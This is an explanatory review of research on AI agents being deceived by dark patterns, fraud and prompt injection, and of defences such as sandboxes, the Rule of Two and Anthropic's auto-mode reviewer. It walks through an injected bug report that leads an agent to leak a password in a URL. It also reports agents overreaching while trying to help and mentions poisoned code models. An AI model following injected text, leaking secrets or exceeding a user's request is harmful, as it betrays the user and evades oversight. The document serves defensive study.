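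Attacks succeeded much more often in the harder tasks, where the agent could no longer contact relatives or colleagues to check a story. He et al. take this as proof that such checks are the main defence. But the fraudsters in those tasks also knew far more about the victim, including medical records and past transactions, so more convincing stories could explain the increase. An employer would still be wise to give human employees and agents a way to check stories, though an agent may not use it.

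### Whether agents are easier to deceive than people

Two studies have tested people and agents on the same deceptive websites. Both use dark patterns, interfaces designed to steer users into choices against their interest, such as a pre-ticked box for a paid subscription. Dark patterns work without injected commands, so these studies measure something close to ordinary gullibility.

Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *SusBench*, used a browser extension to insert dark patterns into 55 real consumer websites. They told 29 participants, with a median age of 25, that they were taking part in a simulated shopping experiment, and gave each of them 10 to 20 tasks. Afterwards, 25 of the participants said they believed the dark patterns came from the websites themselves. The participants avoided 67.5 percent of the patterns. The best of five agents, Browser Use running on GPT-5, avoided 68.3 percent,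 and the others avoided between 62.4 and 66.0 percent.

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) reports a much worse result for agents. It uses 600 tasks on artificial websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones, and compares six agents with 200 people, who didn't know that the sites contained dark patterns. The table gives the share of tasks in which a dark pattern worked.

| | SusBench | DECEPTICON, artificial sites | DECEPTICON, real sites |
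|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 31.0% | 33.4% |
| Agents | 31.7–37.6% | 59.6–78.5% | 55.0–71.4% |

The two studies have similar results for people but very different results for agents. Chance can't explain the difference, because each group in SusBench completed roughly 300 scored tasks. A sample of that size could miss a real gap of several percentage points, but is very unlikely to miss one of 30 or 40. Even with the same model, GPT-5, dark patterns steered the agent in 31.7 percent of tasks in SusBench and 70.8 percent on DECEPTICON's artificial sites.

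Part of the explanation is how Cuvin and colleagues made the artificial tasks. A program generated a website, an agent attempted the task, and the program used the result to make the dark pattern harder to avoid. Although they ran only one round of this and human reviewers discarded almost 70 percent of the tasks, the process tailored the patterns to agents rather than people. This can't be the whole explanation, because patterns from real websites steered the agents almost as often.

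The software around the model also differed, with GPT-5 running inside Browser Use in SusBench and inside a simpler program in DECEPTICON. Among the DECEPTICON agents, dark patterns worked least often on the only one built on Browser Use, which ran on OpenAI's o3, but they still worked more than half the time.

The studies also differed in what agents had to resist. In SusBench, a claim that many other customers had signed up might appear beside a button for a free trial, and the agent passed if it declined the trial. People and agents together resisted such claims about 93 percent of the time. In DECEPTICON, such claims steered agents between 60.0 and 94.1 percent of the time, and people 17.7 percent of the time. Tasks there can involve choosing a product, such as the best air fryer, and an agent may treat a claim of popularity as evidence about which one is best. An agent that readily refuses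 an unwanted extra may therefore still be easy to mislead about the choice its user delegated.

SusBench's scoring probably also narrows the gap between people and agents, because the two have little room to differ on patterns that almost everyone or almost no one avoids. One pattern is a fee that the website reveals only if the user clicks on a line of text, and not clicking counts as a failure. People avoided it only 17.6 percent of the time, and no agent did better than 14.7 percent. Nearly everyone avoided another pattern, a button that was merely more prominent than the alternative.

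*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on four purpose-built websites and found that a single dark pattern worked 41 percent of the time on average. The study had no human comparison group.

Cuvin and colleagues also argue that greater capability makes agents more vulnerable. In one family of models, dark patterns worked 38.5 percent of the time on the smallest version and 73.7 percent on the largest. This would count against OpenAI's expectation about highly intelligent models. But the smallest version completed only 11.7 percent of its tasks, compared with 38.6 percent for the largest, so it may often have failed before it reached the dark pattern.

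Developers have since replaced the models in all three studies. Two 2026 studies, one by He and colleagues and one by Tan and colleagues, tested newer models, but they used fraud and phishing and included no people for comparison. Their results therefore can't show whether today's agents are easier to deceive than their users. They do show that a single figure is a poor measure of how easily a model is deceived. In He and colleagues' study, which used separate Chinese and English tasks written to suit each culture, GPT-5.4 fell for 18.1 percent of the Chinese tasks and 43.1 percent of the English ones.

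SusBench suggests that an agent sent shopping is about as gullible as a young adult who shops online every week, while DECEPTICON suggests that it is about twice as gullible. In both studies, roughly a third or more of the traps worked, so a user deciding how much to delegate should limit what the agent can spend, whichever study is right.

### People who watch an agent at work

An employer can also supervise a worker who might be deceived. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this kind of supervision with 22 people and 16 websites, each containing one dark pattern. Each participant did the tasks on eight of the sites alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing the tasks on the other eight. Participants could pause a recording, let it continue to signal approval, or skip the rest if they disagreed with the agent's actions.

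People avoided the 16 patterns an average of 72 percent of the time when working alone and 85 percent when watching the agent. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show an improvement in 10, no change in 4 and a decline in 2. About 11 people did each task in each condition, so the two declines could easily be due to chance.

Much of the improvement probably came from the agent. In an earlier part of the study, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 patterns by itself and paused to ask the user about the other five. If the recordings resembled those runs, participants could succeed at those 11 tasks by letting the video play, and they did avoid between 91 and 100 percent of those patterns. The results for the other five patterns are better evidence of what participants contributed.

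| Dark pattern | Avoided alone | Avoided while watching |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default setting | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Unnecessary registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |

Supervisors did better than people working alone on four of the five, but on average they avoided only 54 percent. Tang and colleagues report that participants often ended a task because the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, so they could avoid a trap without knowing that it was one. This is useful, and good managers often catch problems the same way, but it would not help with an injection whose effects look like normal work.

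Participants also noticed less when they watched the agent work. They said they had noticed no manipulation after 66 percent of supervised tasks, compared with 59 percent of tasks they did alone. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent made its choices, and eight described switching between its written plan and its actions. Someone who supervises an employee can ask for a reason before the next step, but these participants were watching a recording and couldn't ask questions. A live agent that explains its choices might have been easier to supervise.

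### Phishing as a human baseline

Phishing research is the largest body of evidence on how often people fall for deceptive messages at work. Ho and colleagues studied ten phishing emails and found that, on average, about 13 percent of recipients clicked. The most effective email, about a change in holiday policy, fooled 30.8 percent.

Training made almost no difference to how many employees clicked on the holiday email. The rate was 31.0 percent among untrained employees and between 29.9 and 32.0 percent in the four trained groups. Training made a larger relative difference with a weak lure about a login problem, which fooled 3.4 percent of untrained employees and about 1.1 percent of trained ones. Employees who had just completed the hospital's annual security course clicked about as often as those who were overdue for it, so the course had no detectable effect. Employers therefore have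 good reason to restrict what staff can do instead of relying on their caution. This supports OpenAI's model of the workplace, though it doesn't settle whether its model of the agent is right.

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) contrasts human failure rates of roughly 9 to 20 percent in phishing simulations with email agents that can fail more than 97 percent of the time. These rates are not directly comparable, because the agents' figure comes from configurations that the researchers deliberately optimised to make them fail, and the human simulations had no equivalent step.

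The two kinds of rate also count different events. Ho and colleagues recorded a failure when an employee clicked on a link, though some of them might have become suspicious on the next page and closed it before typing a password. The study by He and colleagues counted an attack only when money moved or sensitive information leaked, so by that measure a click rate overstates human losses. On the other hand, Ho and colleagues counted employees who never opened a phishing email as successes, while an agent told to process the whole inbox has to read every message, including the attacker's.

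Selecting the best email makes an even larger difference. The average over ten emails is the success rate of an attacker who picks one at random. An attacker who tried all ten and kept the best would have fooled 31 percent of employees, more than twice the average. Tests of agents often report attacks that were selected this way and then revised repeatedly against the agent itself. No one has optimised emails against a hospital's staff as persistently, so the published human rates probably understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

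A fair comparison would give people and agents the same inbox and job, let the attacker practise equally on both, and count only attacks that end in harm. It would also have to account for repeated attempts. An employee who clicks 13 percent of the time looks fairly dependable against a single attempt, but most staff at UC San Diego Health clicked at least once within eight months.

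## The view that software should decide in the user's place

The last of the four views extends the argument for limiting a deceived worker. Users approve nearly every permission prompt, so asking them adds little protection, and developers would do better to limit the agent instead.

Warnings and training are meant to change how much a user relies on an agent, while limits on what the agent can do change how dependable it is. If the mail user's agent had been unable to write to strangers, she could have delegated her inbox just as casually and lost much less.

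Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as people give agents more access. A developer can cap the damage by having someone supervise the agent or by restricting what it can do. Anthropic has put most of its engineering effort into restrictions, and it recommends stronger ones for users who are less able to judge an agent's actions. The typical user of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can't read a shell command as a programmer usually can, so Cowork runs code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the user's own.

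### Bounding what the agent can touch

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the sandbox in Claude Code. The operating system restricts every shell command the agent runs, and any program that command starts, to changing files in the agent's working folder and connecting to approved servers. Both limits are necessary because a manipulated agent could send out secret files without the network limit, and could break out of the sandbox and regain network access without the file limit. If the agent tries to reach something outside these limits, the software asks the user.

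Inside these limits the agent doesn't need permission, and in Anthropic's own use the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 percent. That figure measures interruptions, not harm, but fewer prompts also take less time to check. In the earlier example, a user who spent ten seconds on each of ten prompts used $1.67 worth of time to avoid an average loss of $1.00. With 84 percent fewer prompts, she would use about 27 cents' worth. As long as the remaining prompts still covered the dangerous actions, checking would be worth her time if she caught more than 27 percent of failures, about twice the rate Anthropic measured for people.

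A sandbox mainly protects what lies outside it. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a sandboxed agent can still damage the code of a project it is allowed to change and leak data over any network connection it has. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, so the user has to run the whole program in a container or virtual machine to confine the agent's file tools and its connections to other services. SC Media adds that most agents come with the sandbox switched off, and that a sandbox doesn't prevent misuse of passwords the agent needs.

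A sandbox would have done little to protect the mail user. Her agent's job was to read private messages, and she had allowed it to send mail, so the sandbox would have blocked neither.

### Keeping three capabilities apart

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads content that strangers can influence, and can communicate with the outside world. He proposes removing any one of these, which prevents the theft. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95 percent of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security.

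Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into advice for developers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of the three capabilities in one session. Meta broadens the third to include changing data or systems, so the rule covers a deleted database as well as a leaked one. An agent can also swap one capability for another during a session. For example, it can browse the web first, then lose its outside connection before it opens private systems.

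Meta's main example is an email assistant much like the mail user's. The developer could let it read only messages from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The first option would leave most of an inbox unread, and the second would defeat the assistant's purpose. The third would have suited the mail user, because the agent could have summarised all forty messages, and the email carrying her tax documents would either have failed to send or been shown to her as a draft she had never asked for.

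She would still have had to read that draft. When a task needs all three capabilities, Meta calls for human approval or some other reliable check, so the hardest cases may go back to the person whose attention was the problem. Meta itself mentions users who blindly confirm a warning. The rule helps by making such requests rarer and their content easier to judge. It does not address false statements in a summary, which Meta classes as a less serious consequence.

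Developers can also restrict how untrusted text influences an agent's choices. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. In one of the paper's designs, the agent commits to a plan before it reads anything. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss's address. An instruction hidden in the calendar could change the wording of the email but could not add a recipient or another action.

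An agent with a fixed plan can't respond to what it finds, but many people want an agent for their mail so that it can react to messages. In a stricter design, one model plans and acts but never sees text from strangers, while a second model reads that text but has no tools. According to SC Media, no mainstream coding agent has adopted this design.

Users often create the dangerous combination themselves by connecting tools from different companies, and Willison says developers can't protect them when they do. In June 2026, OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, a single setting that applies part of the rule, as Willison describes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. It limits ChatGPT's outgoing requests with fixed rules, so no model has to judge whether a request is safe, but injected text can still distort an answer. OpenAI's head of security said the mode is for people at elevated risk, because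 it sacrifices some functions. Users therefore have to decide whether they are at elevated risk, but only once rather than at every prompt.

### How auto mode reviews an action

Fixed limits can't distinguish a file the user wanted deleted from one she didn't when both are in the same folder. An automatic reviewer is meant to make that distinction. In March 2026, Anthropic released one for Claude Code, called auto mode, as an alternative to approving each action or switching off the checks.

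Auto mode first screens what the agent reads and passes on suspicious text with a warning to distrust it and keep to the user's request.

The software then lets the agent read, search and edit files inside the project without review, because programmers can inspect and undo the edits with version control. Shell commands, web requests, actions through outside services and changes to files outside the project generally go to the reviewer, which at launch was the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Auto mode also suspends broad standing permissions, such as the rules for "python" many users had written, because these would let the most dangerous commands skip review.

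The reviewer model works in two stages. It first answers yes or no to whether the action should be blocked, with instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the first answer is to block, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. This reserves the slow, compute-heavy reasoning for the few actions that look suspicious.

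At both stages, the reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the contents of files and web pages so that a stranger's text doesn't reach the reviewer directly. It also removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a website for validation. The reviewer never sees the file, but it sees the agent try to send passwords to a site the user didn't mention, which is enough reason to block the attempt.

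Anthropic also tried showing the reviewer the agent's messages and the contents of files, but this made it worse at catching overreach. When the reviewer saw only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest cases of overreach but blocked things the user had plainly requested. Under the arrangement Anthropic chose, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

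When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user.

### What the March 2026 tests found

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

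| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only actions that the first has flagged, so it can release actions but never block new ones. This reduces false alarms but increases misses. Anthropic accepted about 39 more missed leaks in every 1,000 in exchange for about 81 fewer false alarms in every 1,000 ordinary actions.

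False alarms matter because harmful actions are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and the reviewer misses harmful actions at the rates measured for overreach. Only about one block in 90 would be justified with the first stage alone, and about one in six with both stages. But these false alarms go to the agent, which usually finds another way to continue, so they take little of the user's attention.

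The 17 percent figure is very uncertain because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 percent, and that range accounts only for sampling error. The test also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected cases in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage, which may have made the results look better than they would on new cases.

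The two miss rates measure different dangers. The 52 cases came from agents that went too far in trying to help. The synthetic leaks are closer to what an attacker wants, and many were disguised, but Anthropic generated them itself. An attack must also get past the screening and the agent's own resistance, so neither figure is the rate at which attacks on users succeed. If 5 percent of injections got past the agent and the reviewer independently missed 5.7 percent of the resulting leaks, about one injection in 350 would succeed. The true figure would probably be higher, because an action that looks like part of the task is more likely to get past both models.

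In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had since given the reviewer more information, such as whether a code repository is public, and designed it never to approve data leaks, even at the user's request. The safety company Apollo Research tested the reviewer with synthetic attacks before and after a round of improvements, and the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Those attacks differ from the ones used in March, so the figures don't show how much the reviewer has improved on the earlier tests.

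### Whether one fallible model can guard another

When auto mode appeared, Willison was unconvinced because a model's decisions are not deterministic. He wanted coding agents to run by default in a sandbox, whose limits don't depend on a model's judgement. In August he accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but he wanted more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection.

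Anthropic largely agrees about the order of defences. It describes the reviewer as one layer inside a sandbox and "not a substitute for one". A reviewer that compares actions with the user's request also cannot catch some failures. If a stranger tricks the user into making a harmful request, the action will match the request, and only a limit on files or connections can stop it.

A reviewer can also misjudge a command because it lacks information about the command's effects. The same clean-up command may delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, ran auto mode with other companies' models as both agent and reviewer, and 14.8 percent of their test tasks ended in harm. When they first ran each command in a sandbox and gave the reviewer a record of the effects, the share fell to 10.0 percent. These rates don't apply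 to Anthropic's reviewer, but the drop is a good reason to combine review with sandboxing.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, object to automatic reviewers more fundamentally. They call it circular to protect one model with another, since whatever manipulates the agent may also manipulate the model guarding it. They also argue that users' requests are too vague to determine which actions are allowed. A user who asks for a bug fix doesn't say which files are off limits, and even a perfect model can't supply information that only the user has.

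The circularity objection is weaker when the reviewer never reads the stranger's text, though the two models may still share blind spots. The point about vague requests is stronger, and Anthropic's own results support it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

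The user knows what she meant, but this protects her only if she thinks about it when an approval prompt appears. Wang and colleagues concede that constant prompts turn people into "OK-button machines". They suggest asking only about risky actions and settling ambiguities before the work begins, while the user is still thinking about the task. This fits the evidence that Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual actions.

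They also argue that practice has already settled the matter. They found that, as of April 2026, 15 of 21 agent products asked for approval at runtime and none used a model to check actions against the user's intent. But Claude Code's auto mode, released in March 2026, appears to be such a check, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in default on every plan in recent versions.

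The disagreement is also narrower than it looks. Wang and colleagues count limits on which folders and networks an agent can use as human participation, and 16 of the 21 products had such limits. But these limits could equally count as software deciding for the user. A person who confines an agent to one folder decides once, and the software applies that decision thousands of times without asking her again. That seems the best use of her judgement, if she can tell in advance what the agent will need.

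### How far to rely on the reviewer

Auto mode spares the user most decisions about individual actions, but she now has to judge how far to rely on the reviewer. Wang and colleagues argue that people can't calibrate their trust in a safeguard they can't see. If the reviewer allows a harmful action, it runs without alerting the user, just as a harmless one does.

Anthropic lets users print the reviewer's rules, see which destinations it trusts, and open a list of recent denials that names the rule behind each one. By default, the reviewer trusts only the working folder and the online repositories already linked to that folder. The list of denials covers only blocked actions, so a user can use it to check whether the reviewer is too strict, but not whether it is too lenient. The rules are also written in ordinary language for a model to interpret, so a user can read one without knowing how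 the reviewer will apply it to a particular command.

Users may also delegate more because of the protection. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25 percent more pull requests, although these customers may differ from others in other ways. An increase of that size wouldn't cancel the benefit. If the reviewer stops 83 percent of harmful actions, a user would have to delegate about six times as much to face as many as she would with no checks. If it misses 30 percent, the pessimistic end of the range, she would have to delegate a little over three times as much. Giving the agent access to more valuable systems could cancel the benefit sooner, because each miss would then do more harm.

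How much users gain from letting software decide depends on what they did before. Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for users who had switched off all the checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who actually examined every action. In March it said auto mode's reviewer should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. In August, when it made auto mode the default on several plans, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

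A user can follow that advice and keep auto mode by writing a rule that makes the software ask her before particular commands, such as publishing code, whatever the reviewer would have decided. She still has to choose those commands beforehand and read each prompt.

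## Whether care in reviewing code extends to an agent's actions

Programmers should be better than most people at judging an agent's requests. They can read a shell command, and many already practise code review, reading proposed changes before they become part of a program. But with a coding agent, they have to judge both the code it produces and the actions it takes while producing it.

Code stays available after it is written, so a developer can read it later, test it or show it to a colleague. If she finds a fault the next week, she can usually undo the change. But she has to judge an agent's action before it runs, often while she is busy with something else, and some actions leave no trace in the code.

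### How a clean change can hide a leak

Suppose a developer asks her agent to fix a bug that puts the wrong date on invoices. The agent opens the bug report. The stranger who wrote it describes the fault correctly, then adds that the cause depends on the program's settings, so whoever fixes it should read the settings file and look up its "configuration code" at a certain web address. The file contains the password for the company's payment service. The agent reads the file and asks to open the address with the password added to the end, where it appears as a long string of characters. The developer has approved several look-ups that morning and approves this one too. The stranger's server records the password, and the agent then corrects the date calculation.

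She carefully reviews the one-line change, which is correct and passes the tests. A colleague who never saw the agent's requests reads it and agrees. Both reviewed the code correctly, because it doesn't mention the settings file or the web address. Undoing the change would not make the password secret again. She would have to replace it, but she has no reason to think of doing so.

Only the two actions could have revealed the attack, and she may have seen a request for just one of them, since agents often read project files without asking. A log of the agent's actions would show both, but *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey by Wu and colleagues, found that only 41 of 203 developers log or audit what their agents do.

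### What developers said about both kinds of checking

That survey is unusual because it asked the same people how they review code and how they approve actions. Wu and colleagues recruited users of coding agents in August and September 2026, first through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, then through Prolific to reach more people outside North America. They kept 203 of the 583 submissions.

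The researchers first removed 122 submissions for reasons such as missing answers, duplication and failed attention checks. In five of these, the respondent identified itself as a bot or language model. They then dropped 251 of the 379 remaining responses from social media because the respondents finished in under 13 minutes, compared with a median of 24 minutes in the pilot. Finally, they read 38 suspicious responses and excluded seven, including one in which an answer began "A strong survey response would be:".

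Such strictness makes sense for an online survey that pays $6, but it probably also removed some honest people who answer quickly. The researchers set the 13-minute limit after seeing completion times fall into two clusters. The limit removed no Prolific participants, and the main results point in the same direction in both groups, so it probably did not create those results.

In the survey, 64 percent of respondents said they often approve at least one of seven listed types of action without close review. The table compares groups of respondents.

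| Respondents | Often approve at least one type of action without close review |
|---|---|
| Carefully review most or all agent-written code | 64 of 105 (61%) |
| Review less of it carefully | 65 of 97 (67%) |
| Know of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice | 103 of 147 (70%) |
| Know of none | 20 of 46 (43%) |

Careful code reviewers were only slightly less likely than other developers to approve actions this way, and chance could easily explain the gap. But the sample is too small to rule out a real difference. If the true rate among other developers is 67 percent, the results are compatible with a rate of about 45 to 74 percent among careful reviewers. Developers who review code carefully may therefore be somewhat more careful when approving actions, but many still approve them this way.

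The 61 percent may also include fairly careful developers, because someone who lets every web look-up through but studies each deletion counts the same as someone who approves everything. The figures for single types of action are more informative. Twenty-one percent of respondents often approve the reading of passwords or other sensitive files without close review, which is hard to defend. The figure is highest, at 36 percent, for access to the internet and outside services, which is how the password was leaked in the invoice example.

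Developers who inspect diffs, which show the old and new code line by line, less often approved four of the riskier types of action without scrutiny, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. But developers who consult documentation more often approved the reading of secrets without scrutiny, for no obvious reason. Both findings were among six significant results in 76 comparisons, so they need confirming in another sample.

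### Why knowing about incidents went with less care

The gap between the last two rows of the table is much larger, but knowing of an incident was associated with less careful review. Developers who knew of one had about three times the odds of often approving an agent's actions without close review, compared with developers who did not.

Heavy use of agents could produce this pattern even if awareness had no effect. Imagine 100 heavy users, of whom 80 know of an incident, and 100 light users, of whom 30 do. Suppose that 80 percent of the heavy users and 30 percent of the light users approve actions without looking, whether or not they know of an incident. Of the 110 people who know of one, 73 (66 percent) approve without looking. Of the 90 who don't know of one, 37 (41 percent) approve without looking. These rates are close to what the survey found.

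Wu and colleagues tested this explanation by adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents and for how they had been recruited. The odds ratio fell only from 3.02 to 2.76, so the measured differences in use explain little of the gap. But these measures are rough, because someone who asks an agent one question a day and someone who runs five agents all day both count as daily users. The second will hear of more incidents and face many more permission prompts.

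Carelessness could also lead to awareness, because developers who approve actions carelessly are more likely to have an incident of their own. Or awareness might make people less careful, for instance if the incidents they hear about end without serious harm. A survey that questions everyone once cannot separate these possibilities, but an experiment could, by telling a random half of the developers about an incident and then counting how many in each half approve a planted harmful request. The survey does suggest that knowing about the danger is not enough to make developers careful. If awareness made them much more careful, some other difference between the groups would need an even stronger opposite effect to hide it.

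### What would earn an agent more freedom

Wu and colleagues also asked what would make developers give their agents more autonomy. In 66 percent of the 175 usable answers, developers asked for reliability, such as getting the work right and remembering how the project is built. They asked to see what the agent does and why in 35 percent of answers, for limits on what it can reach in 34 percent, and for ways to undo or contain its mistakes in 19 percent. One respondent would give an agent broad freedom if it could not easily "create a large, silent failure".

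Reliability is the easiest of these to judge from code, but it would not have helped the developer with the invoice bug, whose agent fixed the bug perfectly. A limit that kept the agent out of the settings file would have protected the password. A readable record of its actions would have let her discover the leak and replace the password. An undo button would have restored the old date calculation. A developer who gives her agent more freedom because its code keeps improving is relying on evidence about a different risk from the one that freedom creates.

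### Whether developers notice insecure code

Code review is only a good model for approving actions if developers do it well, and researchers have doubted that since before coding agents were common. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) analysed how 47 people, mostly students, completed five short programming tasks in which a mistake could create a security hole. Thirty-three could use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model and 14 could not. On four of the tasks, people with the assistant wrote secure code less often. When the task was to add a student's details to a database, 36 percent of those with the assistant wrote code that was open to SQL injection, compared with one of the 14 without it (7 percent).

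On every task, people with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among those with the assistant, people who gave insecure answers trusted it more than people who gave secure ones. As in HAT-Lab, people rated their trust only afterwards, so misplaced trust may not have caused the mistakes.

The finding about security is statistically fragile, although later papers often cite it. After Perry and colleagues adjusted for participants' backgrounds and for testing several tasks, the assistant had no significant effect on any single task. Its effect across all five narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056).

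The 2023 study *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* added an attacker by using a poisoned model, one trained on planted examples so that it would suggest insecure code in response to certain requests. Professional developers who used it to generate code from a description accepted the poisoned code in 70 to 90 percent of instances. Unlike a prompt injection, this attack happens long before the user types anything, but both leave the user with plausible code that somebody has tampered with.

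More recent experiments have not found that assistants make code less secure. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, asked 159 developers, most of them freelancers, to build part of a website with the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. Working solutions, scored from 0 to 5 for security, averaged 2.07 with the free version, 2.26 with the paid version and 1.81 without AI, but the differences were not statistically significant. Insecure password storage was about half as common with Gemini, at 19 percent compared with 40 percent without it. Better models may explain why these results differ from Perry's, though the tasks and participants also differed.

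Overconfidence has lasted longer. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional developers do one task with GitHub Copilot and one without any AI. The developers knew that their solutions would be assessed for security. No solution was fully secure in either condition, but participants said their solution was insecure after only three tasks with Copilot and eight without. The standard was demanding because a single missing protection made a solution insecure, and the difference between conditions could be due to chance. Copilot therefore doesn't seem to have caused the overconfidence, but developers were still overconfident when they used it.

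Only two participants deliberately raised security with Copilot. One asked for a security review and received several recommendations, but didn't change the code. But when Mousavi and colleagues reopened the saved sessions and told Copilot to improve the code's security, it corrected 13 of 14 cases in which the code allowed an outdated encryption standard. It was less dependable on other flaws, correcting only 42 percent of the cases in which the code failed to check that it had reached the right server.

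Many developers judge suggested code by its appearance. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) reports a survey of 269 people, recruited from one large technology company and one university, about tools that suggest the next edit, which the user can accept with a keystroke. In the survey, 28.6 percent said they always review these edits thoroughly, but only 12.3 percent said they check them for security, and 55 percent said they accept code because it looks clean. An attacker can exploit this reliance on appearance, as with the harmful package in HAT-Lab.

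Review also matters more than it used to. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), based on interviews and observed coding sessions with 15 engineers, describes how developers who use AI think about security less while writing code and more while reviewing it. If their review mainly checks whether the code works, they may not think about security at either stage.

### How closely people read AI-written code

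Developers look longer at code when they believe AI wrote it. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and varied the labels so that some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw it without. On one 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds of looking time, an increase of 60 percent. On very short passages, it made almost no difference.

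Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. But their eye movements, which get shorter when people read closely, stayed the same length. Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants spent more time without being more thorough. That may be too harsh, because someone who reads for 60 percent longer could be thinking harder about the code even if her eye movements don't change. The experiment can't show whether participants were more thorough, because the researchers planted faults in the files but didn't measure how many faults participants found.

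The labels gave the name of an invented AI tool, the time and the prompt. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, some of them to check that the code did what its author had asked for. This is a sensible check on the code. In the invoice example, the code would have passed it, because the prompt would have asked for a corrected date.

Records from open-source projects seem to show much less attention. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests that people wrote with an AI agent to pull requests that people wrote alone in the same projects. Among accepted pull requests, 79 percent of those written with an agent had no review or comment from any person other than the author, compared with 19.8 percent of those written alone. Projects also accepted the pull requests written with an agent faster, on average.

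| Author's share of the project's existing code | Written with AI | Written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Upper half of contributors | 1.03 days | 2.32 days |
| Lower half of contributors | 0.62 days | 1.82 days |
| None | 0.18 days | 3.68 days |

The last row is the strangest, because projects normally take longest over newcomers' work, and here they accepted it in about four hours. Gao and colleagues suspect, but did not check, that people use AI for easier tasks. The last row may also include people who were not newcomers. The researchers measured each person's share of the code just before the project's first AI-assisted pull request, so somebody who joined later and became its main developer would still appear there. Someone who could accept her own changes may also have read the code closely as the agent wrote it, without leaving a comment.

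Other evidence points to a smaller difference or to none. Fewer than 2 percent of the accepted pull requests that agents submitted by themselves had no human response. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that people took part in 42 percent of the reviews of agent-written pull requests and 47 percent of the reviews of human-written ones. Software agents did the rest alone. But about a quarter of people's comments on the agent-written pull requests were instructions to an agent, so taking part did not always mean assessing the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-generated code. The extra rounds could reflect greater care or worse code.

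Developers therefore don't generally neglect AI-written code. But even the most attentive of these reviewers mainly saw the code, because a pull request doesn't normally list the files an agent read or the addresses it opened.

### What this means for experienced users

Experience seems to help people judge code, which gives some support to the view that users learn to rely on AI sensibly. In the Gemini experiment, developers with more years of programming wrote more secure code, and several described using their own knowledge to check Gemini's output. Security training, however, made no significant difference.

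It supports that view less well for actions, because developers get much less feedback on them. A bad line of code often causes a visible fault eventually, whereas a bad approval may never be noticed. Practitioners also told Salerno and colleagues that they understand agents mainly through what they can observe and review, and understand less of what happens out of view.

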